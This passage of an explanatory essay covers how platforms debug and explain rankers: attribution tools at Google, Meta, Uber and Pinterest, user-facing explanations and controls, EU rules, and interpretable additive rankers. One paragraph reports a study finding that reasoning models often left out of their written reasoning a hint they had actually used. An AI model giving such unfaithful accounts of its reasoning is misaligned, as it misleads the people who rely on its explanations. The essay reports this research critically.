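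In the embedding case, a fault in the encoded values made the decoded vectors 30,000 times longer than they should have been. The importance of the two embeddings rose more than 200-fold and 140-fold. The diagnosis led to a repair of the input. It also led the team to later add a step to the model that normalises such values, so that a similar fault would do less damage.

The test is small, and the team designed most of the faults in it. It also checks only whether the faulty feature appears in the list of 30. Even when it does, most of the listed features are healthy, and Vishnampet and colleagues do not report how long experts took to find the faulty one or how often they picked the wrong one.

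The team judged the scores by whether they helped find the faulty feature, and it acknowledges that accurate attribution was not its main goal. It also tried calculating the scores continuously and sending an alert whenever a feature's importance changed. These alerts had low precision because importance can also change when users behave differently or the model learns something new, and the system could not easily distinguish these causes from a fault. The team still finds the continuous scores useful because they are already available when another signal prompts an investigation.

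That second admission qualifies the Google story, where the first sign of trouble was an alert about a feature's importance. There is stronger evidence that attribution scores help narrow down a known problem than that they help discover one.

HawkEye uses both of Meta's methods, starting with correlation for a quick list of features and following with ablation, which is slower but gives stronger evidence. If no feature looks responsible, engineers can compare the model's weights with those of earlier stable versions, or look for extreme values inside the network and trace them back to an input. Meta says that understanding a model's internal state is one of the hardest parts of this work and has no standard solution.

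### Following one request at LinkedIn

An attribution score can't explain the absence of an item that the ranker never scored. For faults of that kind, engineers need a debugging console. *Relevance Debugging and Explaining at LinkedIn* (Qian and Qiu, 2019) presents one that follows a single request through the company's services. The front end passes the request to a service that distributes it among others, such as those for members and jobs. Each of these runs on many machines, any of which may be down or hold old data. A feature's value in the live system may also differ from its value in the model's training data.

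The console shows which services handled the request and how long each phase took. It also shows each item's features and score, the model that produced the score, and how the list of items changed between services. If a recruiter complains that her job advert does not appear in a search, an engineer can see whether the jobs service returned the advert, what score it received and whether a later step removed it. The engineer can also compare the advert's features with those of one that did appear.

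Engineers can also experiment on the request by switching to another model or overriding a feature, then seeing what changes. Overriding one feature is effectively a manual ablation, and it tests the whole system, while an attribution dashboard tests only the ranker. Because results depend on when the request is made, the services also record features and scores so that engineers can replay an old feed. LinkedIn restricts replay to its employees and limits how long it keeps the data.

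Qian and Qiu list search, the feed, job recommendations and notifications among the products whose teams used the tools, but they give no measurements. Their console also depends on separate services to inspect. Since 2019, some companies have begun merging the stages of ranking into a single model, which leaves fewer services to inspect.

### Integrated gradients at Uber

Uber has made attribution a routine part of building models. *Enabling Deep Model Explainability with Integrated Gradients at Uber* (October 2025) describes how the company's engineers added integrated gradients to Michelangelo, the platform on which Uber trains and runs its models. Many of these models set prices, estimate arrival times or detect fraud, so Uber's experience is only partly about ranking.

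Uber's engineers tested integrated gradients by ablation, disturbing the features it rated highest and measuring how much the model's performance fell. They did the same for the top features according to SHAP, LIME and the importance scores of XGBoost, a decision-tree program. Disturbing the features chosen by integrated gradients caused the largest fall, both in models that predict a quantity and in models that predict a category. Uber publishes no figures for this comparison. The result supports the claim that these models depend on the top-rated features, but it is weaker evidence that each feature receives the right share of the credit for a single prediction.

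In one case, a feature that was irrelevant in training became dominant in production because the data had shifted. The team quickly saw this in the attributions and corrected a data pipeline. In another, a product team added new signals about users' behaviour to a large model. Attributions showed that these signals strongly influenced the top-ranked results, which helped justify the cost of collecting them.

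Making this practical took considerable engineering. Software could not calculate gradients from the files Uber used to serve models, so the platform now keeps a second, raw copy of each model. Running the calculation on many machines in parallel cut the time by more than 80 percent in some cases. Explanations still take too much computation to produce while a user waits, so they run offline.

The engineers also admit that choosing a baseline and the layers to examine "still requires deep model knowledge". For a category such as a city, someone has to select the layer where the category becomes an embedding. The platform offers zero, the mean, the median or a value set by hand as the baseline, and the choice can change the result. Users therefore need some understanding of the model before the tool can help them understand it better. Meta avoids part of this problem by fixing the baselines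 in advance, which suits its narrower purpose.

Methods that rely on random sampling can also give different explanations for the same prediction. Samiei, Roy and colleagues, in *Addressing Stability in Classifier Explanations*, studied models that detect abusive ads at Google. When they calculated Shapley values twice for one prediction, the second most important feature changed, and the two features pushed the prediction in opposite directions. The explanations became stable once the software averaged about 100 samples each time it estimated the effect of missing features. The tested model had fewer than 100 features, so a large ranker may need a different number of samples. Google's engineers have since used such explanations to look for training data that gives away the answer and for bugs in the systems that store features.

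### Removing features that do little

Engineers can also use importance scores to identify features a ranker could do without. Every feature costs money to collect, store and process, yet teams find it easier to add one than to remove one.

Airbnb's search team found early on that permutation importance scores were more reliable for features at the bottom of the list than for those at the top. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) reports that interpretability "took a step back" when the team replaced decision trees with neural networks. The team tried removing one feature at a time and retraining, but the differences were no larger than the usual noise between training runs, probably because the remaining features could make up for the lost one. Permutation importance ranked the number of rooms among the most important features. But shuffling that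 feature had produced homes whose room count did not fit their price or number of guests, so the score was based on listings that could not exist. If shuffling a feature changed nothing, however, the model probably did not depend on it.

*FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has turned this observation into a routine. Pinterest's software keeps an original and a shuffled copy of the data in memory, so it can test each feature by swapping in one shuffled column. With 3 million examples, testing another feature takes 41 seconds, compared with 45 minutes for a separate run. Pinterest can therefore calculate the importance of every feature daily and look for those that rank near the bottom for a long time.

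These features become candidates for removal, but Pinterest doesn't trust their individual scores. In one experiment, 189 groups of features looked unnecessary when the software shuffled them one group at a time. This slightly improved accuracy at predicting whether users would open a Pin, and the separate gains added up to 6.6 percent. Shuffling all 189 groups together produced a gain of only 3.1 percent. For clicks, on a different measure of accuracy, it reduced performance by 3.8 percent. Features that overlap can replace each other when only one is missing, and a feature that is useless for one prediction may be necessary for another. Arun and colleagues conclude that individual scores are useful for ranking candidates but too unstable for deciding what to remove.

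Pinterest therefore tests candidates as a group, retrains the model without them and runs an experiment on live users. For a search model with 111 features, it considered removing 32, 48 or 59. All three versions passed every offline test, but the live experiment showed that removing 59 features made a secondary measure worse, so Pinterest removed 48. Removing eight features from a ranking model cut its parameters by 29.9 percent and saved hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. A three-week experiment found no significant fall in clicks or saved Pins.

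The removals could still have harmed groups too small to affect the averages. Pinterest checked the search model separately in the United States and the rest of the world, but the model serves more than 45 languages, and Arun and colleagues acknowledge that this two-region check cannot reveal harm to individual languages.

Meta uses importance scores to shrink features' embedding tables instead of removing the features. These tables take up much of a ranker's memory, and Meta's engineers usually save space by cutting the largest ones most. Khazane, Saad-Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Embedding Pruning for Large-Scale Recommendation Models*, cut the tables of the least important features most. In tests on three models, this saved more memory than cutting by size, and it either hurt accuracy less or improved it more. One model could train on 80 graphics processors instead of 112.

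On one of the three models, pruning raised prediction error by about 1.4 percent compared with no pruning, while the size rule raised it by about 2.2 percent. Meta considers a change of 0.02 percent significant.

The team tried shuffling and Shapley values on that model, and shuffling gave better results. Khazane and colleagues suspect that Shapley values would have needed far more data to become reliable. A method's theoretical advantages may therefore matter little when an engineer can get only a rough estimate.

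In the same study, the importance scores went out of date over time. After one month, fewer than 12 of the 100 most important features had changed, and after two months, between 20 and 34 had. An engineer who relies on importance scores to understand a ranker can therefore be partly wrong about it two months later.

### From broken inputs to learned behaviour

These accounts come from a few very large companies, and other teams may work differently. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), based on interviews with engineers who build news recommenders, found that most debugging was manual and unsystematic. When asked about explainable AI, many engineers talked about messages for readers, such as those on Netflix, rather than tools for themselves. Some did examine maps of article embeddings, and one had noticed that sports articles formed a clear cluster while other topics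 were mixed together.

At the largest companies, AI agents now help investigate and improve models. Meta (2026) has built an agent that runs experiments on its ads rankers. Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, describe a Meta system that bases some of its proposals on analyses of a model's internal state, and engineers review the work at each stage. *AURA* (2026) presents agents that look for faults in a recommender by examining user sessions, code and data. They might propose that the ranker gives too much weight to popularity when it has little data about a user. The developers call such a proposal a "root-cause hypothesis" because it does not establish the cause. Engineers are expected to verify it before changing anything, so they need to know enough to judge a diagnosis they did not make.

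A few engineers have used importance scores to learn how a working ranker behaves. Pinterest engineers found through ablation that a ranker relied much more on users' past behaviour than on other information, such as the content and quality of Pins. They changed the model's design to correct this, and the other features' importance scores rose. Airbnb engineers learned something similar without attribution, using a tool called TopBot to compare the listings ranked at the top with those at the bottom. The top listings were cheaper but had similar reviews, so the team realised that the ranker was not using reviews as they had expected.

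Most of the documented successes instead involve problems with input data. Data went missing at Google, arrived in the wrong form at Meta and shifted at Uber, and attribution scores helped engineers find the affected feature. These cases are good evidence that attribution tools help with diagnosis, at least when the fault lies in the inputs, but much weaker evidence that engineers know what their rankers have learned. Google's monitoring and Meta's root-cause system both compare a feature's importance with its importance at another time or in training. If a ranker had learned from the start to favour divisive posts, its importance scores could stay steady, and neither system would give engineers a reason to investigate.

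## The case that explanations inform users and give them control

Users can't inspect a ranker's inputs, but they often know things about themselves that the inputs leave out. A woman whose shopping page fills with fishing rods knows that her brother is the one who fishes. Suppose the page shows the message "Because you bought a fishing reel", with a button that removes the purchase from her history. She can then see what went wrong and correct it in two taps, without knowing how the ranker works.

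Platforms generalise from situations like hers to argue for user-facing explanations. They argue that people need an honest main reason for what appears on the screen and, beside it, a control that acts on that reason. On this view, people do not need to see the model's internals.

### Why the reason needs a control

Facebook began explaining to users why they were seeing individual posts in 2019. Sethuraman announced the feature in *Why Am I Seeing This?* and reported that people in the company's research had found transparency insufficient "without corresponding controls" and wanted to be able to act on what they learned.

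Users may also have mistaken inferences to correct, because their behaviour is an ambiguous guide to their interests. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, points out that a person may finish a video because she enjoys it, because it frightens her or because she is checking whether it is true. Watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these reasons.

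Meta reports the same problem in its own data, where some users like a post and then ask to see less. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook now also surveys users directly. Each day it picks viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the video matches their interests. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who receives the survey and who ignores it, then use them to train a small additional layer for the main ranking model. Meta would have little use for this survey if clicks and watch time already revealed what people wanted. But the survey doesn't include an explanation of why viewers were shown the video, so it supports the case for listening to users more than the case for giving them explanations.

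Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, gave another argument in 2023. In Platformer's *Meta's Nick Clegg on how AI is reshaping the feed*, he said that ranking is invisible and therefore hard to explain to a layperson, and that "the worst fears and the worst suspicions" fill the gap. When feeds contained only followed accounts, users could easily see why each post appeared, and they could remove an account's posts by unfollowing it. Recommendations widened the gap by weakening both this understanding and this control. Fortune (2023) reported that AI recommendations then supplied over 20 percent of the content in Facebook and Instagram feeds. By June 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, was writing that the main feed on every major app consists mostly of accounts the user never decided to follow.

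Clegg's argument has a weakness because an explanation that is merely plausible would calm suspicion as well as a faithful one. The platforms' case therefore depends on the explanations being faithful, which only audits can establish.

### What the messages report

Companies explained ads before they explained posts. Google put an explanatory link beside its search ads in 2011, and Facebook launched "Why am I seeing this ad?" in 2014. Ads are easier to explain because users see them partly as a result of the advertiser's choice of audience, which the platform can report. Facebook's tool drew on basic demographic details, interests and website visits. In 2019 the company added details about customer lists. Users whose email address or phone number had been uploaded by an advertiser could see when this happened and whether the advertiser had worked with a marketing partner.

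She could not have guessed this from the ad. Still, the explanation covers only how she became eligible to see the ad. Suppose a shoe company targets women aged 25 to 40 in Leeds, a group of 60,000 people. All of them would get the same explanation, although a ranker decides which of them see the ad today. In February 2023 Meta began to mention the ranker's role. It added a summary, by topic, of the activity on and off its apps that may inform its machine learning models, and examples of how the models connect topics to ads.

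"Why am I seeing this post?" combined two kinds of information. It gave the source of the post, such as a friend, a group the reader had joined or a page she followed. It also listed what "generally has the largest influence" on the order of posts:

- how often she interacts with the person, page or group
- how often she interacts with that type of post, such as videos or links
- how popular the posts are that the people, pages and groups she follows have shared

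The source is a fact about one post, while the list of influences describes Facebook's ranking in general. The list is therefore closer to global importance than to local importance, even though Facebook illustrated each influence with examples of people's interactions. In the toy feed, popularity would belong on such a list even though it did nothing to put post A above post B. DailyAI's *Meta outlines AI ranking systems and introduces more user control* reported in 2023 that Meta planned to extend post explanations to Reels, its short videos, on Facebook and Instagram.

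Other companies built similar messages. In 2019 YouTube began telling people, under some suggestions from unfamiliar channels, that viewers of a channel they knew also watched this one. In 2021 Google expanded its "About this result" panel to show, for instance, whether a page contained the search words or related terms, and whether other pages using those words linked to it. The following year it opened My Ad Center, where people can ask for more or fewer ads on a topic or from a brand. In December 2022 TikTok added a panel that draws on a handful of possible reasons, including the viewer's activity, the accounts they follow, and whether a video is recent or popular in their region.

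Defenders can argue that a short menu of reasons doesn't have to describe a ranker with thousands of features, as long as each reason points to something the user can change. "Because you follow this account" meets that condition, since the user can unfollow the account. "Because you watched similar videos" meets it if the app lets users delete videos from their history, as YouTube does. "Popular in your region" doesn't, because the user would have to move to change it.

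### What system cards add

System cards can help people explain what a platform predicts about them. Meta published 22 cards for Facebook and Instagram in June 2023. In Meta's *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023), Clegg presented greater openness and better controls as parts of one commitment and offered experts more detailed information.

Some of what the cards disclose would surprise most users, who could not learn it by scrolling. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the card for suggested posts, lists a prediction of whether a user will take a screenshot of a post, based partly on which posts she has captured in the past 180 days. It also lists a prediction of whether she will share a post privately on other platforms, based partly on the accounts whose posts she has shared on WhatsApp over the same period. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations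 AI system* lists a prediction of how informative a post is, which uses an input generated by a large language model.

The cards are much less informative about how much each factor counts. Meta says Facebook uses thousands of signals to rank posts from friends, groups and pages, but a card shows only about five for each prediction. It gives no weights and doesn't show whether a signal raises or lowers the prediction. Two of the five inputs listed for the chance that someone will like a suggested post are "Features of the post" and "The current time". Users can't compare how much different actions count, as they can with X's published weights. Meta deliberately discloses less about the signals that identify problematic posts, because people could use the details to evade them.

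It is also hard to get people to read the cards. Meta found in its research that people want to explore a card when the information is relevant to them, but every Facebook user sees the same card.

### From reasons to editable interests

Since late 2025, Meta has given users an editable list of the topics its system associates with them. Mosseri explained the reasoning in the June 2026 essay, which Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm* reproduces. He concedes that no human can read a neural network and explain why it predicted that someone would like a video, but argues that "you can't have agency over a system that lacks an interface you understand." He proposes a better interface rather than a simpler model.

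Instagram calls its version "Your Algorithm". According to Social Media Today, the company began testing it for Reels in October 2025, and extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and then to the main feed. All US users had received the Reels version in December 2025. They can add and remove topics, and use a separate field to list topics they want to see less of. Social Media Today reports that tapping a topic shows examples of the videos it covers, which helps because a label such as "fitness" could mean marathon training or diet advice.

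In February 2026, Meta's text-based network Threads introduced "Dear Algo", which lets people address the algorithm in a public post. Its successor, "Your Algo", followed on June 16 (Ammon News, *Social media's next evolution*). On October 13, Facebook introduced a version that accepts requests in ordinary language (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). In Trattner's example, a user can type "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos", which would be awkward to express through a menu.

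**How the list comes about.** Mosseri compares embeddings to coordinates on a map where similar things lie close together. A photo of an actor's outfit lies near a video by his stylist, and both lie near the topic "men's fashion". Until recently the system had only the coordinates, but large language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words. Mosseri does not explain how Instagram chooses topics for one person. The simplest method would be to find the clusters that contain posts that person has watched, liked or shared. This would fit Facebook's version, which starts from a list that the system builds from each user's actions in the app.

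When a Facebook user writes that they are interested in a topic, large language models interpret the request and the system combines it with its existing signals. Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session, and it described the mechanism further in an engineering post on November 10, 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added topic receives extra weight for a limited period.

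Suppose the ranker gives a pottery video a score of 0.14 and a football clip 0.16. A user adds pottery to her list, and a temporary weight raises scores for that topic by a quarter. The pottery video now scores 0.175 and moves ahead. When the extra weight ends, the video's score falls back to 0.14 unless her behaviour has changed the predictions. If she has watched pottery videos to the end, the ranker may now give them 0.17 without the extra weight, but if she has scrolled past them, the football clip returns to the top.

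The extra weight therefore works like a trial period. This makes sense for a new interest, about which the ranker has little or no data. It works less well for someone who watches every football clip the app shows him but wishes he didn't. His behaviour will keep contradicting his request, and after the trial period the ranker may give his behaviour more weight.

Several of Meta's other controls also fade, as the company's own descriptions and Trattner's account show:

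| Control | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| "Interested" or "Not interested" on a Facebook post | Raises or lowers the score of that post and similar ones | Temporary |
| Snoozing suggested posts | Removes suggestions from the feed | 30 days |
| Adding a topic on Facebook | Gives the topic extra weight | A limited period |
| Resetting Instagram's recommendations | Gives the user a fresh start | Personalisation resumes with later interactions |

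The two buttons in the first row used to be called "Show more" and "Show less". Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022) introduced them and later noted the name change, although Facebook's system cards still used the old names in June 2026. The direct change to the score expires, but pressing a button may have a longer effect than the table suggests. The card for suggested posts lists a prediction of whether someone will click "Show more", and its inputs include every post on which that person has done so in the past 180 days.

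Trattner objects to treating a user's instruction as one more signal, because the user can't tell when it will stop working. He would let softer preferences such as "show less" adapt over time, but he thinks an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated duration unless the user changes it, even if the user reads a related article. He also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and to explain what will appear instead. TikTok tells users that its topic controls won't eliminate a subject entirely.

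Meta does offer some firmer controls. Its *User Control*, a list from March 2026, includes "Hidden Words", which lets a vegetarian hide suggested posts whose captions or hashtags contain "steak". Because this is a filter, the user can predict what it will do and notice when it fails. But it misses a picture of a steak with no caption, which a topic control might catch.

The list of topics may not show what the ranker uses. Mosseri's account suggests that the list is a separate summary, because the ranker works with coordinates and a language model supplies the words afterwards. A cluster labelled "men's fashion" might affect the score because of something narrower, such as short videos edited in a particular style. Some of the ranker's inputs do concern topics, and the card for suggested posts mentions how many seconds a person has viewed posts on each topic. But Meta has not publicly shown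 that these are the topics on the list.

Once a user adds pottery, the topic becomes a real input, and "because you added pottery" can be a faithful reason for showing a video that would otherwise have ranked lower. The same does not hold for topics that the system inferred. If she removes "men's fashion" and sees fewer suits, she learns that the control works, but not why she was shown suits before. "Your Algorithm" could therefore be good for steering recommendations even if it explains them poorly, and that may be enough for most of its users.

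It is uncertain how many people will use the control. Social Media Today predicts that hardly anyone will, because people want apps to infer their interests without effort, and suggests that Meta is counting on this. AI recommendations have driven growth in the use of Meta's apps, so widespread editing could hurt the company. Ammon News describes the opposite incentive, since feeds that match people's wishes more closely keep them in the app longer. Neither outlet gives usage figures. Low use alone would not defeat the platforms' argument, since the woman with the fishing rods needs the control only once. But it would leave most people with the default feed, and Trattner warns that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for those who never open the settings.

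Users also can't control much of the system through the list. In June 2026 it covered topics, while Instagram was still working on requests for particular people, moods and types of content. When the Reels version spread to English-speaking users worldwide, Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* noted that users could not ask for fewer ads either. A topic list also gives no control over the weights, so a user can't use it to make Instagram stop counting watch time.

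### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, makes part of what the platforms argue for a legal duty. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options for changing them. They must explain why the system suggests certain information to the user, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A platform that offers several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them directly from the part of the service that shows the ranking.

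Article 27 requires only a description of the system, which a general page can provide. Article 26 sets a stricter rule for ads. A person must be able to find out from the ad itself which main parameters determined that she would see it and, where possible, how to change them. European users therefore have a legal right to an explanation of an individual ad, but Article 27 gives them no such right for an individual post.

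Meta's cards list far more inputs than Article 27 requires, but they give little information about the inputs' relative importance because they omit the weights. A company that relied on such cards alone would have difficulty meeting the article's requirement to explain relative importance.

Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Trattner notes that neither article requires a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback controls with swift and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to help judge whether a platform complies with its duties towards children. The Digital Fairness Act, now in preparation, may cover unfair personalisation.

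Enforcement has covered users' choice of feed as well as disclosure. In June 2025 the Commission made binding a set of commitments by the shopping platform AliExpress, including some on the transparency of its recommender system. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make its feed without profiling easier to reach and to stop returning users who had chosen it to the personalised one. Meta said it would appeal.

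The act also requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Trattner wants tests that check whether controls keep working, for example whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than in a suitable baseline.

In a 2025 ruling, case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice set a more demanding standard for individual decisions. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract of about 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. She asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this rating. Under the EU's data protection law, people can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

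The court agreed with the platforms that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, is not a sufficient explanation, because an ordinary person could not understand it. But the explanation must cover the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, so a convincing account that does not match the calculation would not be sufficient either. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

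The right covers automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing the next video usually won't qualify, though automatically ranking job applicants might. The ruling is still a useful model for feeds because the court suggested that an adequate explanation could tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For Ana's baking clip, the explanation might be, "If you had not finished so many short videos, this clip would have been 40th instead of third." This describes the result of an ablation, using the change in the clip's position instead of its score. To produce it, a platform would have to alter her history and rank the candidates again, which takes far more computation than choosing an explanation from a fixed list.

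## The case that explanations only sound right and that rankers should be readable instead

The EU court wants an explanation to match the calculation behind a decision. Sceptics doubt that a message or chart added to an unreadable ranker can do that. They argue that a summary short enough to read must leave out most of what a large ranker does, and that readers can't tell what is missing. The company that writes the summary also benefits if the summary is reassuring. Sceptics therefore want companies to build rankers that people can read instead of explaining unreadable ones.

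### Why a summary is wrong somewhere

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is the best-known version of this argument. Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that if an explanation matched a model in every case, a company could use the explanation and discard the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If explanations are right 90 percent of the time, about five of the reasons attached to a feed of 50 posts would be wrong, and readers wouldn't know which ones.

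An explanation can also predict a model's output well but give the wrong cause. Rudin's example is COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to the software's scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that includes race can approximate the scores of a model that never uses it.

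Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Either name would fit Facebook's list of what generally most influences the order of posts.

Some explanations are accurate but leave out too much. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that an image classifier relied on. In one of Rudin's examples, the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. The toy feed had a similar problem with popularity, which added 10 points to each post's score and so could not explain why one ranked higher.

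Researchers usually publish the map for the correct label only, which hides the problem, and feeds hide it in the same way. Ana sees "Because you like baking" under the clip the app showed her, but not under the hundreds of baking clips it left out, so she can't notice that the reason fits them equally well.

Rudin also warns that an engineer with an unreliable explanation has to troubleshoot two models instead of one. Meta's experience with ablation weakens this objection for engineers who are looking for faulty features. They can check each feature on a list of 30 suspects against the data, so a wrong entry wastes some time but need not mislead anyone for long. Users cannot check the explanations they are given in this way.

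### Secrecy, skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in algorithms. First, companies may keep an algorithm secret to protect their business or to stop people from gaming it. Second, most people cannot read code. Third, a learned model with many inputs works in a way that does not correspond to human reasoning, so even an expert with full access cannot follow it.

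A company can end the secrecy by publishing its code and help people without technical skills by writing in plain language, but neither step makes the model itself easier to follow. A sceptic would say that many user-facing explanations treat this difficulty as a translation problem, as if the ranker had human reasons that only needed to be put into ordinary words.

Secrecy can also be profitable. Rudin compares COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs, with a model of three if-then rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes. The two are about equally accurate, but it is hard to see how a company could charge for the three rules. Social platforms don't sell individual predictions, so this motive applies to them only in part. They earn money when people keep using the app, which gives them a different reason to prefer explanations that please users.

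### Describing a choice and justifying it

*Tagsplanations* (Vig, Sen and Riedl, 2009), a study of film recommendations, distinguishes descriptions from justifications. A description reports how the system chose an item, while a justification gives the user a reason to accept the item, and that reason need not reflect how the system chose it.

Suppose a film service recommends a thriller to a viewer because people with similar ratings liked it. "People who rate films as you do liked this" is a description of how the service chose the film, while "You enjoy films with a twist ending" is a justification, a reason the service didn't use. The justification may be true of both the viewer and the film, and it may help her decide whether to watch, which is often all she wants. But if she wanted fewer such films, it would lead her to the wrong cause. A justification becomes misleading when the product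 presents it as the cause, as messages that begin with "Because" do.

Spotify went further and let listeners' responses influence which reason to show. *Explore, Exploit, and Explain* (McInerney, Lacker and colleagues, 2018) describes Bart, a system for the app's home page, which groups recommendations into shelves, each with its own explanation. Bart is a contextual bandit, a method that usually picks the option with the best predicted result but sometimes tries others to learn how well they do. According to Spotify's patent on the method, *Personalizing explainable recommendations with bandits*, Bart predicts a response, such as a click or a listen, for any combination of item, explanation and context, then retrains on what people did.

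Suppose a listener clicks on a jazz playlist 6 percent of the time when the shelf is called "Because you played Miles Davis" and 9 percent of the time when it is called "Popular with jazz fans". Spotify's Bart will usually show the second title. Both titles can be true, but the 9 percent measures how well the reason persuades, and a target based on clicks does not reward a reason for being faithful. The wording is also part of the cause, since the playlist might not have appeared without it. Companies are unlikely to print the full explanation, which is that the system predicts the listener will click on the playlist if it is called popular with jazz fans.

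Language models make justifications easy to write. A platform can give a language model the titles of the videos Ana has watched and the title of the one the ranker chose, then ask for a friendly sentence connecting them. That sentence is based on titles, while the ranker used embeddings and perhaps the length of the clip. Because a language model can connect almost any history to almost any video, the sentence will sound reasonable whether or not it gives the real cause.

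A platform could test the explanation "Because you like baking" by ablation, removing Ana's baking history and ranking the clip again. If the clip keeps its place, the explanation fails the test. To pass such tests regularly, the language model would need information about what affected the ranking. The platform could supply feature attributions, but the language model would then repeat any errors in them in smoother prose.

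A single model that both recommends and explains would not necessarily do better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Stronger models have since replaced both, and the questions were not about recommendations, but the test shows that a model can write a coherent account of its own answer and leave out something that determined that answer.

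### Rankers made of curves

The sceptics' remedy is a ranker whose scoring rule is also its explanation. One candidate is the generalised additive model, in which each feature has its own curve. To score an item, the ranker finds the height of each curve at the item's value and adds the heights:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the item's features, and f₁ to fₙ are the learned curves. A curve can take any shape that fits the data. A hotel ranker could learn, for example, that distance from the centre hardly matters within the first kilometre but matters a great deal beyond it. Anyone can then read from the curve exactly how much two extra kilometres lower a hotel's score.

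This design avoids several of the difficulties with attribution. Each feature adds the same amount to the score regardless of the other features' values, so ablation and Shapley values give identical shares if they use the same baseline. To see why hotel A ranks above hotel B, one can subtract B's height on each curve from A's. This requires no baseline, and the differences add up to the gap between the two scores.

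Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models*, adapted the method to ranking at Google. Context, such as the user's region or device type, is the same for every item in a list, so a separate curve for it would add the same amount to every item's score and leave the order unchanged. They therefore use context to set the weights of the other curves.

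Suppose hotel A gets 0.8 for price and 0.3 for distance, while hotel B gets 0.4 and 0.9. For someone on a laptop, the weights are 0.7 for price and 0.3 for distance, so A comes first with 0.65 to B's 0.55. On a phone the weights are reversed, perhaps because people with phones are already out looking for a room, and B comes first with 0.75 to A's 0.45. People can inspect these weights as easily as the curves. In data from the Chrome Web Store, adding context raised NDCG for the top five results from 34.9 to 39.9 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the learned weights for users in the United States and Britain were similar.

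A small neural network learns each curve. Because the ranker is trained to improve the order of the results instead of reducing the error in each score, the features whose curves span the widest range of heights tend to matter most to the ranking. Software can then replace each curve with a few straight lines. On two public benchmarks, this reduced the computing time per query from almost 50 milliseconds to 2 or 3. Accuracy did not fall on Yahoo's data. On WEB30K, a larger version of the MSLR benchmark, NDCG for the top result fell from 44.3 to 41.6, possibly because the lines fitted worst where there were few examples, and some of those examples had high scores.

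### What the curves cost

Even before this simplification, the additive ranker was less accurate than an ordinary neural network. On WEB30K, its NDCG for the top five results was 43.3, about 5 percent below the network's 45.4. Zhuang and colleagues also fed the heights of the curves into an ordinary network, and this combination reached 46.3, better than either model alone, but nobody can read its final step. They report no comparison with an ordinary network for the Chrome Web Store, the only one of their three datasets that records what users clicked or installed.

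The loss arises because separate curves cannot represent interactions. In the toy feed, a post gets 4 extra points if it has both closeness and topic match. If all four combinations of these two features are equally common, the best additive version gives 4 points for closeness and 3 for topic match, and subtracts 1 from every post. Now take two unpopular posts by a close friend. One is old and on a topic the reader likes, while the other is fairly recent, with r = 0.75, and on a topic she doesn't like. The original rule gives them 7 and 6.5 points. The additive version gives them 6 and 7.5, reversing their order. Zhuang and colleagues suggest allowing a limited number of paired features, which would fix this case but would complicate the display.

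Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved the predictions significantly. This is a good argument for readable models when people have organised the data into named columns, but a weaker one for a feed that learns from a long record of what each person watched. Even on WEB30K, which has named features, the additive ranker lost accuracy.

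Large platforms would notice the difference. Meta considers a change of 0.02 percent in one model's prediction error significant. Prediction error and NDCG are different measures, but a company that cares about changes that small is unlikely to give up 5 percent of ranking quality voluntarily. A sceptic can answer that, on a feed, accuracy usually means how well the system predicts clicks and watch time. Losing some of that accuracy would clearly cost the company money, but it might do users little harm.

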